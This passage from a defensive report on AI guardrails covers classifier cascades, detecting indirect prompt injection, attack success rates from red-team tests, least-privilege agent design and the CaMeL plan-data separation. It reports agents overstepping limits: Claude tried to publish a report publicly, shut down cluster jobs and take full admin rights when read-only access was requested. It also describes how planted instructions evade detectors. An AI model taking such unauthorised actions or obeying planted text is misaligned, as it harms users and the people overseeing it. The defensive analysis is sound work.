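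The evidence on security is weaker. Anthropic built all four systems and ran the study, although it used outside red-teamers. Each rate is based on one to 13 vulnerabilities, and the team changed the rewards and half of the questions before testing the last two systems. The systems also protected different Claude models. The change from separate classifiers to an exchange classifier is the easiest to explain, because it closed a gap that attackers had already used.

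The earlier cascade had a lower refusal rate than the final system. On the mail assistant's traffic, the cascade would refuse about 360 exchanges a day, the final system 500, and the separate classifiers 730. The paper also compares the final system's 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% from Anthropic's 2025 test, which suggests a nearly eightfold improvement, but the final system refused only about a third fewer exchanges than the separate classifiers in the table.

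### How OpenAI and Google combine their checks

OpenAI also uses a cascade for biology and cybersecurity, but its first step screens for subject instead of harm. According to the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a fast classifier checks whether an exchange concerns one of these subjects. If it does, a reasoning model similar to gpt-oss-safeguard decides which type of risk, if any, the reply falls under and blocks high-risk replies.

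A topic check is easier to design because it doesn't have to distinguish a vaccine researcher from an attacker. If an attacker only invents a good excuse, the question still goes to the reasoning model because its subject is still biology. But harmless biology questions go there too, which could be expensive for a service with many students and scientists. Anthropic's probe, by contrast, is meant to clear such users at the screening step.

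OpenAI published the share of harmful test cases that its monitor caught when checking prompts, when checking replies and overall. The card doesn't define "overall". The last two columns assume that "overall" counts cases that either check flagged, and that all the figures come from the same cases.

| Area | Prompt | Reply | Overall | Expected if errors were independent | Implied correlation of misses |
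|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 87.7% | 89.7% | 94.8% | 98.7% | About 0.4 |
| Cybersecurity | 74.9% | 79.8% | 80.6% | 94.9% | About 0.8 |

In biology, the monitor missed 5.2% of cases, four times the 1.3% expected if the two checks erred independently. In cybersecurity, checking both the prompt and the reply caught less than one percentage point more cases than checking the reply alone. The test cases were chosen to be difficult, so the monitor probably misses a smaller share of ordinary harmful requests. The results suggest that two checks can miss many of the same cases even when they cover different parts of an exchange.

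In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested a cascade with two thresholds for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. A probe scores each prompt. The system allows prompts that score below the lower threshold, flags those that score above the upper one, and sends only those in between to a language model, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash. This saves the cost of running the language model on obvious attacks, but the system also flags a harmless prompt without a second check if the probe scores it above the upper threshold.

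This cascade made fewer weighted errors than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone, at about one-fiftieth of the cost, though the margins of error were wide. The weighting counted a false alarm on an ordinary prompt ten times as heavily as a missed attack, so the result might differ for a developer with other priorities.

The study also found that a simple probe that averaged over the whole prompt missed 99% of attacks hidden in very long inputs, because the harmless text diluted the harmful part. A more complex probe, which took the highest average from any ten-token window, missed 3%. Neither had trained on long inputs. But when another model rewrote attacks as natural-looking stories, the second probe missed 42% of them and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21%. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their methods do little to stop attackers who adapt.

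### Keeping the delay short

Suppose an input check takes 0.3 seconds, the main model takes 2 seconds and an output check takes 0.4 seconds. Running them in order makes the user wait 2.7 seconds.

OpenAI's guide recommends starting the input check and the main model at the same time. If the check flags the request, the software cancels the model's work and sends a refusal. Otherwise the check finishes long before the answer does, so the total falls to 2.4 seconds. The developer pays for some discarded answers, but this costs little when flags are rare. Several input checks can also run in parallel. The delay then depends on the slowest one, but the developer pays for them all.

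Running checks in parallel with the model is risky if the model can use tools. The mail assistant, for example, might send a message before the input check finishes. The software can let the model start writing, but it must hold every tool call until the relevant checks finish.

Output checks also have to work while the model is still writing, because users read the reply as it appears. In GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, the two larger models in the GPT-5.6 family, classifiers read the model's activations during higher-risk uses. If the activations suggest that harmful content may be coming, the system pauses the text while another check examines it, then continues if that check finds no harm.

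With this arrangement, most users notice no delay. If 5.5% of exchanges need another check that takes one second, the average delay is 0.055 seconds, but a biologist whose questions regularly trigger the probe would often wait the full second.

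## Detecting hostile instructions in what an AI system reads

Content classifiers detect harmful subject matter, which makes them a poor defence against indirect prompt injection. A planted instruction to forward the latest invoice mentions nothing dangerous, and it is an attack only because a stranger wrote it; the mail assistant's user might ask for the same thing. *INFUSE* (2026) tested 19 models with 41,824 simulated attacks and found that safety classifiers built for chat worked poorly on instructions planted in the material an agent reads.

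### Why a model can obey a document

Web developers faced a similar problem with SQL, the language that programs use to query databases. Suppose a website looks up customers by name, and its software pastes whatever a visitor types into a database command. A visitor who types a piece of SQL instead of a name can change the command, for example to return every customer's record. Parameterised queries reliably prevent this attack, which is called SQL injection. The software sends the command with a placeholder for the name and sends the name separately, so the database never interprets the name as part of the command.

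A language model does not separate instructions from the other text it processes. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre explains that a model only predicts the next token from all the text so far. He gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. If a candidate hides a sentence in a CV telling the model to approve it, the model receives that sentence in the same way as the recruiter's instructions.

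Chat software labels text as coming from the developer, the user or a tool, and it can stop outsiders from forging the labels. But the model processes the labels as tokens, like the rest of the text. Whether it gives a passage less authority because of its label depends on what it learned in training, and the software does not enforce those levels of authority.

David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable" and doubts that anyone will ever prevent prompt injection as completely as SQL injection. OpenAI has also said that prompt injection will probably never disappear completely, according to Fox News' *OpenAI admits AI browsers face unsolvable prompt attacks*. The argument applies to current models, and a future design might keep instructions and data apart. For now, developers can only make a model less likely to follow hostile instructions, or try to detect those instructions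 before the model follows them.

### Marking untrusted text

The simplest defence is to show the model which text is data. In this technique, called spotlighting, the software puts separators around a retrieved message or inserts special markers into it, and the system prompt tells the model not to follow instructions found there. Google uses a version of it for email and other outside content in its Gemini assistant, according to The Hacker News' *Google Adds Multi-Layered Defenses to Secure GenAI from Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025). A related method repeats the user's request after the retrieved text to remind the model of its task. *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (2026) includes this method among its baselines.

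Marking needs no training and almost no extra computation. A company can use it with a rented model, as long as its software tracks which text came from outside. Strengthening the model's written instructions can also help. This was the most effective single defence tested in *INFUSE*, although its effect on ordinary tasks varied between models.

The weakness of marking is that the markers and the attack share one channel. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) concludes that marking makes attacks take more effort but does not change this. Attackers can also imitate the format of trusted text. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which such imitation was among the most successful classes of attack against both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

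### Training the model to resist

A developer who controls the model's training can teach it to rank instructions by source. The system prompt usually ranks highest and the user second, while text from documents and tools has no authority of its own. Training uses examples in which these sources conflict and rewards the model for following the higher-ranked one.

Ranking instructions works only if the labels are right. If a user pastes a stranger's email into the chat, any instruction inside it gets the user's rank. Ranking also helps most when two instructions plainly conflict, and a careful attacker avoids such conflicts. In the competition, every harmful action was related to the agent's current task. In one scenario, the user asked for urgent emails, and the attacker tried to make the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read.

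Indirect injection also seems harder to resist than direct injection. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that OpenAI measured GPT-6 Sol's robustness at 99.99% against direct attacks and 97.13% against indirect ones. If these second-hand figures are right, indirect attacks succeeded nearly 300 times as often, though the two tests may have differed in difficulty.

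Fine-tuning can also teach a model to ignore instructions inside data, as with Meta's SecAlign models. Each training example combines a genuine task with data that contains a planted instruction, and the model learns to prefer the answer that does the task over the one that obeys the planted instruction. Fine-tuning this way requires access to the model's weights, so a company that rents a model has to rely on the supplier to do it.

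A rule for when a model should ignore instructions in a document is hard to state, because users sometimes want the model to follow them. A programmer may ask a coding agent to set up a project by following its installation guide. The agent has to follow instructions in the guide to do the job, but if it follows all of them, it will also follow any that an attacker added.

Fine-tuning may also fail against attacks unlike those in the training data. Dziemian and colleagues took 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model in the competition, and tried them on the other models, including SecAlign-70B. The attacks succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time, depending on the model.

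### Checking the text with a separate detector

An injection detector is a classifier that reads a document or tool result before the main model acts on it. For example, a small model from ProtectAI scores the text for risk and rejects it if the score is above a threshold. Meta's PromptGuard 2 works similarly, and *RAISED* (2026) uses it to represent filtering defences in a comparison with marking and fine-tuning. These detectors only produce a score, so a planted instruction can't make them send an email, but it can be worded to get a low score.

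David C advises against relying on a list of known attack phrases, which attackers can easily reword. A trained detector is better at catching reworded attacks but has trouble with ordinary mail, which is full of instructions. A colleague might ask the human reader to send the signed contract to Maria by Friday, and an attacker can write a sentence that looks just like that request. A detector given only the message, without the user's instructions to the assistant, may be unable to tell the two apart.

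Most flags would also be wrong, as with other rare harms. If the detector catches 45 of the mail assistant's 50 dangerous messages a day and wrongly flags 0.1% of the assistant's other exchanges, it produces about 1,000 false flags a day, and about 4% of its flags are right.

An activation probe could use evidence that isn't in the text, because the main model's activations may show whether it is treating a passage as an instruction to follow or as information to report. Dziemian and colleagues list as an open question whether such probes could detect attacks that leave no trace in the model's answer. Like the probes for harmful content, they could be used only by an organisation that runs the main model, and attackers who learn how they respond could probably get past them.

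Published defences have often failed against attacks designed to evade them. Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, tested eight defences and bypassed all of them, with attack success rates consistently above 50%. A later study of twelve published defences had a similar outcome.

### How often attacks succeed

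Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for security, ran the competition with support from several AI developers and the British and American government AI institutes. Over three weeks, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. They attacked agents that used tools such as mail and shopping services, agents that wrote code, and agents that operated a computer through its screen. In most of the 41 scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer gave the user no hint of it.

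Participants succeeded 8,648 times, in about 3% of attempts. The success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants still succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds. Successes against each model rose roughly in line with the number of attempts, so participants showed no sign of running out of methods. One group of nearly identical attacks worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

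These rates probably overstate how often a typical real attack would succeed. Participants could see the conversation before the agent read their text, and they knew exactly which action they had to trigger. A stranger emailing the mail assistant's users would have to guess both. However, participants had only one turn to influence the agent, so the competition did not test attacks that build up gradually.

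Anthropic published more recent results in its system card for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026. The table shows results for the model with extended thinking, a setting in which it reasons at length before acting.

| Setting | Test | Success without safeguards | Success with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 40 scenarios, 200 attempts each | 0.56% of attempts, 13 scenarios | 0.18% of attempts, 4 scenarios |
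| Computer use | 14 scenarios, 200 attempts each | 0.54% of attempts, 1 scenario | 0.25% of attempts, 1 scenario |
| Browser use | 129 scenarios, 10 attempts each | 3.70% of attempts, 11 scenarios | No successes |

In the first two settings, the safeguards are what Anthropic calls prompt injection probes, which inspect tool results and flag text that looks like a planted instruction. Anthropic describes what the probes inspect but not how they work, so the figures are not evidence for activation probes in particular. The browser test added a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls, so readers can't tell from the table how much of the improvement came from detection alone.

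Training seems to have made a large difference. Without safeguards, attacks on the earlier Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded in 7.03% of attempts in coding and 31.5% in the browser. But more capable models were not always more resistant, and attacks on the powerful Claude Mythos 5 succeeded in 29.7% of browser attempts. In the competition, models' science scores were only weakly linked to their resistance, and the link could have been due to chance.

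The coding results may overstate Opus 5's resistance to attack, because Gray Swan's attack program had been refined against earlier models rather than Opus 5. No attack succeeded in any of the 129 browser scenarios, but an attacker might still succeed in as many as 2.3% of similar scenarios, at the 95% confidence level.

Outside tests show that models differ widely in how well they resist attacks. Gray Swan (2026) launched a public tracker of AI safety tests in December 2026. The company does private testing for AI developers, but says it pays for the public tests itself and controls what it publishes. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, the best model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, was compromised 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks, compared with 94.3% for the worst, NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. A company that switches to a cheaper model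 could lose far more protection than a detector would restore.

Attacks also still work against finished products. SC Media's *Agentic anarchy* reports that at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, researchers from the company Zenity showed that planted text could misdirect five AI browser products. They made Anthropic's browser extension send phishing emails without the user's knowledge, and made Google's Gemini delete rented servers. Google fixed every flaw they reported, but other companies could not reproduce some of the flaws or did not consider them worth fixing. The demonstrations don't show how many attempts the researchers needed, so the success rate per attempt could be low.

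Tests can also overstate how often attacks succeed. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* describes a model with a reported attack success rate of 62.8% and an actual rate of 0%. The model read the planted text in 41 of 43 attacks but never followed it.

### Why a small failure rate matters

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in *n* attempts is:

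> 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

At 1% per attempt, 100 attempts give 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

| Success per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |

If a model becomes ten times as resistant, an attacker needs ten times as many attempts for the same chance of success. That may be a small obstacle, because sending an email costs almost nothing. Anthropic described a 1% attack success rate in browser use as a meaningful risk.

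Real attempts are not independent, so the formula for independent attempts usually overstates the danger to any one target. The Decoder reports a Gray Swan test in which strong attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time at the first attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within 100. The formula predicts 38% within ten attempts and 99% within 100. Some scenarios were probably much harder to attack than others, so repeated attempts kept failing on them.

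Averages can hide a serious weakness. In Anthropic's computer-use test without safeguards, attacks succeeded 0.54% of the time overall, or about 15 times in 2,800 attempts. All of these successes came in one of the 14 scenarios, where the attacker succeeded about 7.5% of the time. A developer whose product resembles that scenario would greatly underestimate the risk by relying on the average.

Repetition can also help an attacker more than the formula suggests, because a successful attack can be reused. When Dziemian and colleagues reran attacks that had beaten Claude and GPT models on the same models, at least half worked again. An attacker could test hundreds of versions on a private account, then send only the one that worked. Its chance of working on each recipient's assistant would be closer to 50% than to 1%, at least if that assistant is set up like the attacker's.

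### What detection still achieves

A detector that misses some attacks can still protect users if it makes failed attempts risky for attackers. David C notes that attackers will probably have to refine their methods, so failed tool calls may reveal an attack early. Anthropic similarly notes that its own tests allow far more attempts than a real attacker could safely make.

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *s*, and each failure gets the attacker blocked with probability *d*. The probability that the attacker ever succeeds is:

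> *s* / (1 − (1 − *s*)(1 − *d*))

Blocking attackers after failed attempts lowers their chance of eventually succeeding, even if the main model remains just as easy to fool. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who is never blocked will eventually succeed. The chance of eventually succeeding falls to about 17% if 5% of failures lead to a block, and to about 5% if 20% do.

The calculation assumes that a blocked attacker stays blocked and that the developer sees the failed attempts. But an attacker can often open another account, and the developer can't see attacks practised on a copy of an open-weight model. Practising on the weakest models helps less against the strongest, since none of the attacks taken from Alibaba's Qwen3 VL worked on Claude Opus 4.5. An attacker who wants to beat a well-defended commercial model will probably have to practise on that model, where its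 developer can watch.

*INFUSE* found that models rarely refused planted instructions openly. When a model quietly ignores an instruction, its user is protected but the developer gets no alert, so a separate detector can be worth running even alongside a model that resists these attacks.

With about 1,000 false flags a day, it isn't practical for the mail assistant to hide every flagged message or call in a person each time. It could still summarise a flagged message and ask the user to confirm before sending anything. This would barely inconvenience honest users, but it doesn't protect against attacks the detector misses, which is why David C puts more weight on limiting what a system can do once it has read a stranger's text.

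## Limiting what an AI agent can do

A developer who can't make a model ignore every hostile instruction can still limit the damage when the model obeys one. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) bases this strategy on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action. The strategy limits what the agent has permission to do, so it doesn't depend on recognising an attack.

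> expected loss = chance that the agent obeys × damage it can then do

Suppose an attack on the mail assistant works 1% of the time and exposes every message the assistant can read. If the assistant can read a mailbox of 40,000 messages, each attack exposes 400 messages on average. A model that is ten times as resistant reduces this average to 40. Keeping the original model but limiting the assistant to the latest 1,000 messages reduces it to 10, and no more than 1,000 messages are at risk even if an attacker finds a method that works every time.

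### Fewer tools, destinations and credentials

Least privilege means giving a program only the access its task needs. A single service often includes actions with very different risks, so OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) recommends approving each action separately instead of the service as a whole. An agent that searches a company's support tickets, for example, doesn't need permission to change them. Developers also have to consider how permissions combine, because an agent that can read private data and send messages outside the company can leak that data, even if each permission seems reasonable by itself.

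An allow-list names the tools or destinations an agent may use and blocks everything else. AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark for agents with tools, includes an allow-list defence in which the model chooses the tools for a task before it reads any outside data, and the software disables the rest. *The Same Zero* (2026) compared this defence with a narrower check on high-risk actions, testing each against 576 attacks on AgentDojo's banking tasks.

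| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 86.6% |
| Tool filter | 0.0% | 25.0% |
| Check on high-risk actions | 0.5% | 79.7% |

The filter stopped three more attacks than the narrower check, a difference that could be due to chance. All three attacks that got past the narrower check changed the user's password. The loss of usefulness is far too large to be due to chance.

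Lists of permitted destinations can be too coarse. An assistant that may write only to colleagues can't send files to a stranger, but Beurer-Kellner et al. point out that an attacker could still make it ask a colleague to approve something dangerous. A list of permitted websites that lets an agent read a page also lets it delete an account on the same site. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) solves this with approved maps of the operations each site offers, but someone has to produce those maps.

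Agents also need credentials, such as passwords or access tokens, to log in to other services. OpenAI recommends short-lived credentials that work for only one task, stored outside the text the model reads. The mail assistant might get a token that lets it read one folder for ten minutes. Stopping an agent doesn't cancel a token it has already passed to another service, so the developer needs a way to stop the agent and a way to cancel the token.

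A sandbox is a closed environment that restricts which files, programs and network connections an agent can reach. If the mail assistant writes a script to sort attachments, the script can run in a sandbox that contains only copies of the attachments and has no network access. A faulty or malicious script could ruin the copies but nothing else. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because developers have to configure each new capability. A sandbox also can't protect data that the agent includes in its answer.

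### Three abilities that are dangerous together

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a simple test for a whole design. It lists three abilities:

- processing untrustworthy input
- accessing private data or sensitive systems
- changing something or communicating with the outside world

Until someone can reliably detect prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these in one session, unless a person supervises it or another reliable check is in place.

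Meta applies the rule to a mail agent much like the one in this report. The developer could let the agent read only messages from trusted senders, keep it away from private data, or restrict its sending to trusted recipients and drafts that a person has checked. Either of the first two options would remove most of the agent's purpose, which is to handle a mailbox that includes messages from strangers, so the developer has to restrict sending.

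The rule is easy to apply before anyone writes code, but it is only a minimum. Meta says the rule does not cover an agent's own mistakes or excessive permissions, and that a design that satisfies it can still fail if a user confirms a warning without reading it.

### Checking each action

An agent can use the same tool for both harmless and harmful actions, so permissions set in advance aren't enough. Developers also check each tool call before it runs. The check can be a fixed rule, such as a maximum payment, or a classifier that estimates whether the action fits the user's request.

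Progent, a system from 2025, compares each tool call with written rules about what the agent may do. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reports that Progent cut attack success from 25.8% to 4.2% in tests with a small open model. An attack the researchers wrote to defeat Progent succeeded 2.6% of the time. The paper describes this as one small data point, since they tried only one type of adaptive attack on a weak model.

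*Bounded Agents* (2026) tested enforcement more directly by assuming the attack on the model had already succeeded. The researchers inserted the attacker's tool call themselves and recorded whether the checks stopped it. In 14 of the failures they analysed (78%), the harmful action was of the same type as the user's own task. If a user has asked a mail assistant to send a message, a rule that only checks whether sending is allowed can't stop an attacker's message. The rule also has to cover the recipient and the content.

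A classifier can take that context into account, but it can also be wrong. OpenAI advises against relying on such a check alone for anything that must never happen automatically. For the mail assistant, a fixed rule should therefore block the most damaging actions, such as deleting the whole mailbox, while a classifier handles less serious cases.

### Why people approve dangerous actions

People who are asked to approve many of an agent's actions stop reading the requests. This weakens what seems like the safest option, especially for irreversible actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding tool approved 97% of permission requests. Most of the commands were probably safe, so that figure alone doesn't prove that users were careless.

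Anthropic's experiment is better evidence. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to do coding work and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. They rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Even so, the decline over a session is consistent with people becoming less attentive with repetition.

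An automated classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic, which sells the tool, ran the study. It used one set of obviously dangerous commands, so the result doesn't show how well the classifier handles subtle ones. In a separate test with attacks designed to defeat it, the classifier still missed 7% of them after improvements.

The testers rejected only six commands that the classifier had allowed, so requiring both to approve every action would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%), barely more than the classifier alone. Asking people to approve every action as well would have interrupted them often and added almost no protection.

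Developers can require approval only for a few actions that are hard to reverse, and show the user exactly what will happen. A prompt like "Send budget.xlsx to this new address?" gives the user a chance to notice a wrong address, while "Allow the assistant to use mail?" gives them little to judge. People may also be more attentive when approving a plan than when approving individual steps. Claude Code users rejected 39% of proposed plans, though many may have disliked the approach rather than spotted a danger.

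### Separating the plan from the data

In the usual design, one model reads outside text and chooses the agent's next action, so hostile text can influence that choice. *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposes dividing the work between two models. A quarantined model with no tools reads the untrusted text. A privileged model handles the user's request and can use tools, but never receives that text. The software stores the quarantined model's answers in named containers, which the privileged model can use without access to their contents. For example, the privileged model can tell the software to display "summary 1" to the user.

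Hiding the quarantined model's output from the privileged model leaves a gap when that output determines what an action does. If the quarantined model has to find a recipient's address in a message, an attacker can make it return a different address. The privileged model would then use that address without seeing it.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), closes the gap by tracking where each value came from. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains how it works:

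1. The privileged model turns the user's request into a short program. The program fixes the possible actions before the agent reads any outside data.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program one step at a time and stores the result of each tool call.
3. When a step requires reading untrusted text, the interpreter passes the text to the quarantined model. That model returns a value in a set format, such as an email address.
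4. The interpreter attaches labels to each value, recording its source and who may read it. A value derived from another one keeps a record of that origin.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares the labels with a security policy. It then allows the call, blocks it or asks the user.

The interpreter makes these decisions by fixed rules, so hostile text can't persuade it to ignore a label.

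### A stranger asks for the user's files

Suppose a stranger sends the user a message telling the mail assistant to send the user's files to the stranger's address. If the user asks only for a summary of the day's mail, the plan has three steps: fetch the messages, summarise them and show the summary. The quarantined model may follow the stranger's instructions, but it has no tool for sending files, and nothing it writes can add a sending step to the plan. At worst, it can produce a false or incomplete summary.

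The next request is harder to protect because it requires sending a file. The user says, "Send Anna the budget file. Her new address is in one of this week's messages." The privileged model writes this program:

```
messages = search_mail("this week")
address  = quarantined_model("Find Anna's new address", messages)
file     = find_file("budget")
send_mail(to=address, attachment=file)
```

The quarantined model reads all of the week's messages, including the stranger's, and returns the stranger's address instead of Anna's. The address has the right format, so a format check lets it through. The labels at that point are:

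| Value | Source | Label |
|---|---|---|
| messages | Outside senders | Untrusted |
| address | Quarantined model, using the messages | Untrusted |
| file | The user's own storage | Private; only the user and Anna's known address may read it |

The developer's policy for sending mail is:

> Send only if the recipient may read the attachment. Otherwise, ask the user to confirm the recipient and the file.

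The stranger's address isn't among the file's permitted readers, so the interpreter stops before sending and shows the user the address and the file's name. This enforces Rule 2 of the assistant's policy, which forbids sending content to anyone the user has not chosen.

However, Anna's real new address would fail the same check, because the file's label lists only her old one. The user therefore sees the same question in both cases and has to recognise which address is right. A stricter policy that refused every unknown address would stop the attack without relying on the user, but it would also block the legitimate request.

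### What CaMeL guarantees

CaMeL's main guarantee is control-flow integrity. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines this as keeping an agent within a plan that depends only on the user's instruction and other trusted information. Untrusted data can influence which of the plan's existing branches the program takes, but can't add new branches. The labels and policies also guarantee that private data goes only where the policy allows.

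Under both guarantees, a planted instruction can still do harm by changing the content of an action that the policy permits. If the user asks the assistant to send the day's schedule to their manager, a malicious calendar entry can't change the recipient, but it can put false appointments in the message.

The guarantees also depend on the initial labels being right. CaMeL treats the user's whole request as trusted, including any pasted text. Someone also has to write and maintain the policies. Willison worries about this because even people with long experience in application security find such policies hard to reason about. A policy that requires confirmation too often would bring back the problem of users who approve everything.

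Finally, information can leak without anyone sending it directly. Suppose a program sends a harmless reminder only if a private file mentions a merger. The reminder contains nothing from the file, but a recipient who knows how the program works can infer from receiving it that the file mentions a merger. Security researchers call this a side channel, and the CaMeL paper demonstrates such leaks in CaMeL itself.

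### What the protection costs

AgentDojo measures how well a defense protects an agent and how much it interferes with the agent's work. It gives the agent 97 ordinary tasks in settings such as banking and workplace chat, then repeats tasks with instructions planted in the data. According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL's developers reported that it completed 77% of tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. None of the attacks CaMeL was designed to stop succeeded. CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many tokens as the undefended agent, so running it would cost considerably more.

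Later tests confirmed the security result but found a much larger loss of usefulness. *SecureClaw* (2026) ran an adapted version of CaMeL against 629 attacks, and none succeeded. But this version completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, while the paper's own system completed 59. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) found that CaMeL completed 18 of 48 tasks with its policies switched on, about half as many as that paper's alternative.

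Both papers promote competing systems, and differences in models and settings could explain part of the gap. But some of the loss seems to come with strict policies in general. *The LLMbda Calculus* also reports that a different system with comparable rules completed 15 of 21 tasks with its policies off and 8 with them on. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) says CaMeL performs tasks about as well as undefended agents, which now seems too optimistic for an agent that enforces strict policies.

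AgentDojo may also make defences look more practical than they are. *AgentDyn* (2026) tested five defences on more open-ended tasks. An undefended GPT-4o agent completed about half the tasks under attack on both benchmarks, but on the new one, every defence added to it sharply reduced the share of tasks it completed.

A fixed plan works worst when the user wants the agent to take instructions from a document. If the user writes "Do whatever my manager asks in this message," the privileged model can't plan the task because it doesn't receive the message. The developer then has to either let the user approve a second plan based on the message or not support such tasks.

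Narisetty and colleagues point out that most security tests of these systems used attacks written before the defence existed. An interpreter with fixed rules should be harder to fool than a detector, but few independent researchers have tried to defeat one with attacks designed for it.

### Choosing a simpler design

Many products don't need a system as elaborate as CaMeL. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues compare six design patterns that each make an agent less flexible but better protected.

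| Pattern | How it limits the agent | What hostile text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing through the results |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before reading outside data | Change the details of an action, such as the text of a message |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Cause a wrong answer about its own document |
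| Dual LLM | The planning model handles untrusted values without seeing them | Corrupt a value, such as an address |
| Code, then execute | The model writes the plan as a program | Corrupt a value, unless labels and policies prevent its use |
| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's request once the model has turned it into a query | Influence the model through the query's results |

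The last pattern mainly protects against hostile text in the user's own request, so it suits public chatbots better than a personal mail assistant.

An action selector would be enough for a shop's chatbot that only links customers to their orders or account settings. It would be useless for summarising mail, because the model never receives the messages. Map-reduce suits tasks such as finding invoices. A separate model instance checks each attachment and answers yes or no, and ordinary software collects the matches. A hostile attachment can be misclassified as an invoice, but it can't affect how the others are classified.

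Beurer-Kellner and colleagues discuss user confirmation, a fixed plan and the dual-model design for the mail assistant. They expect the fixed plan and the dual-model design to reduce usefulness only slightly, because the assistant's choice of actions should rarely depend on what a message says. But they warn that an attacker could hide private data in a draft, which even a careful user might approve. Labels that track the data are therefore more reliable than asking the user to inspect the text.

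### Agents that delegate, remember or use a screen

CaMeL was designed for one agent with clearly defined tools. Its guarantees can fail when one agent passes work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues gave each of three agents its own CaMeL protection and asked them to send a coworker a summary of job applicants. The first agent passed the summary, which included a planted instruction, to the agent that sends messages. That agent treated everything it received as its user's request, so it also emailed the data to an outsider.

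Multi-CaMeL sends trusted instructions and untrusted data through separate channels and keeps their labels attached. In a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with separate protection for each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The last two figures are too close to show much difference on typical attacks. The stronger argument for multi-CaMeL is the demonstrated attack, which separate protection did not stop.

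Memory creates a similar problem. If the mail assistant saves notes from a hostile message on Monday, it must not treat them as trusted on Friday. *SPA* (2026) keeps the labels on stored data so that the same restrictions apply to later requests.

Agents that operate a computer through its screen are harder to protect because they normally look at the screen before choosing each action. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the privileged model write a plan with branches for everything the agent might encounter, such as a login page or a cookie notice. These plans averaged 41 tool calls, compared with about five for CaMeL's plans on AgentDojo. The design kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models.

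Attackers can't add actions to such a plan, but they can trick the agent into taking the wrong branch, for example with an advertisement that looks like a cookie notice. Policies help less here because "click at this position" doesn't show what the click will do. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* therefore checks the requests that the computer sends to websites. This catches some harmful actions even when the agent misidentifies what it is clicking, but it can't easily judge the meaning of free text or restrict programs that don't send such requests.

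### The same limits without an attacker

An agent can cause the same damage by mistake. In an example from OpenAI, an invoice agent finds that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it. The supplier and the amount may be permitted, but nobody authorised the agent to commit the company to a new contract. A rule requiring approval for new contracts would stop the renewal.

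Anthropic describes three similar cases among its staff. When a report failed to upload to an internal drive, Claude tried to publish it on a public site. In another case, Claude tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 units of a computing cluster, which would have destroyed training work in progress. In the third, someone asked for read-only access to billing data, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control. The automated check on tool calls stopped all three actions. OpenAI and Anthropic also disclosed in 2026 that their agents had reached outside systems during tests.

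Separating the plan from untrusted data helps less with such mistakes, because the planning model can misunderstand an honest request. If the mail assistant's planner chooses the wrong Anna for a salary letter, control-flow integrity only ensures that the software follows the wrong plan. The check on the letter's permitted readers still works, because it compares the recipient with the file regardless of what caused the mistake.

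## Measuring a guardrail on fixed test sets

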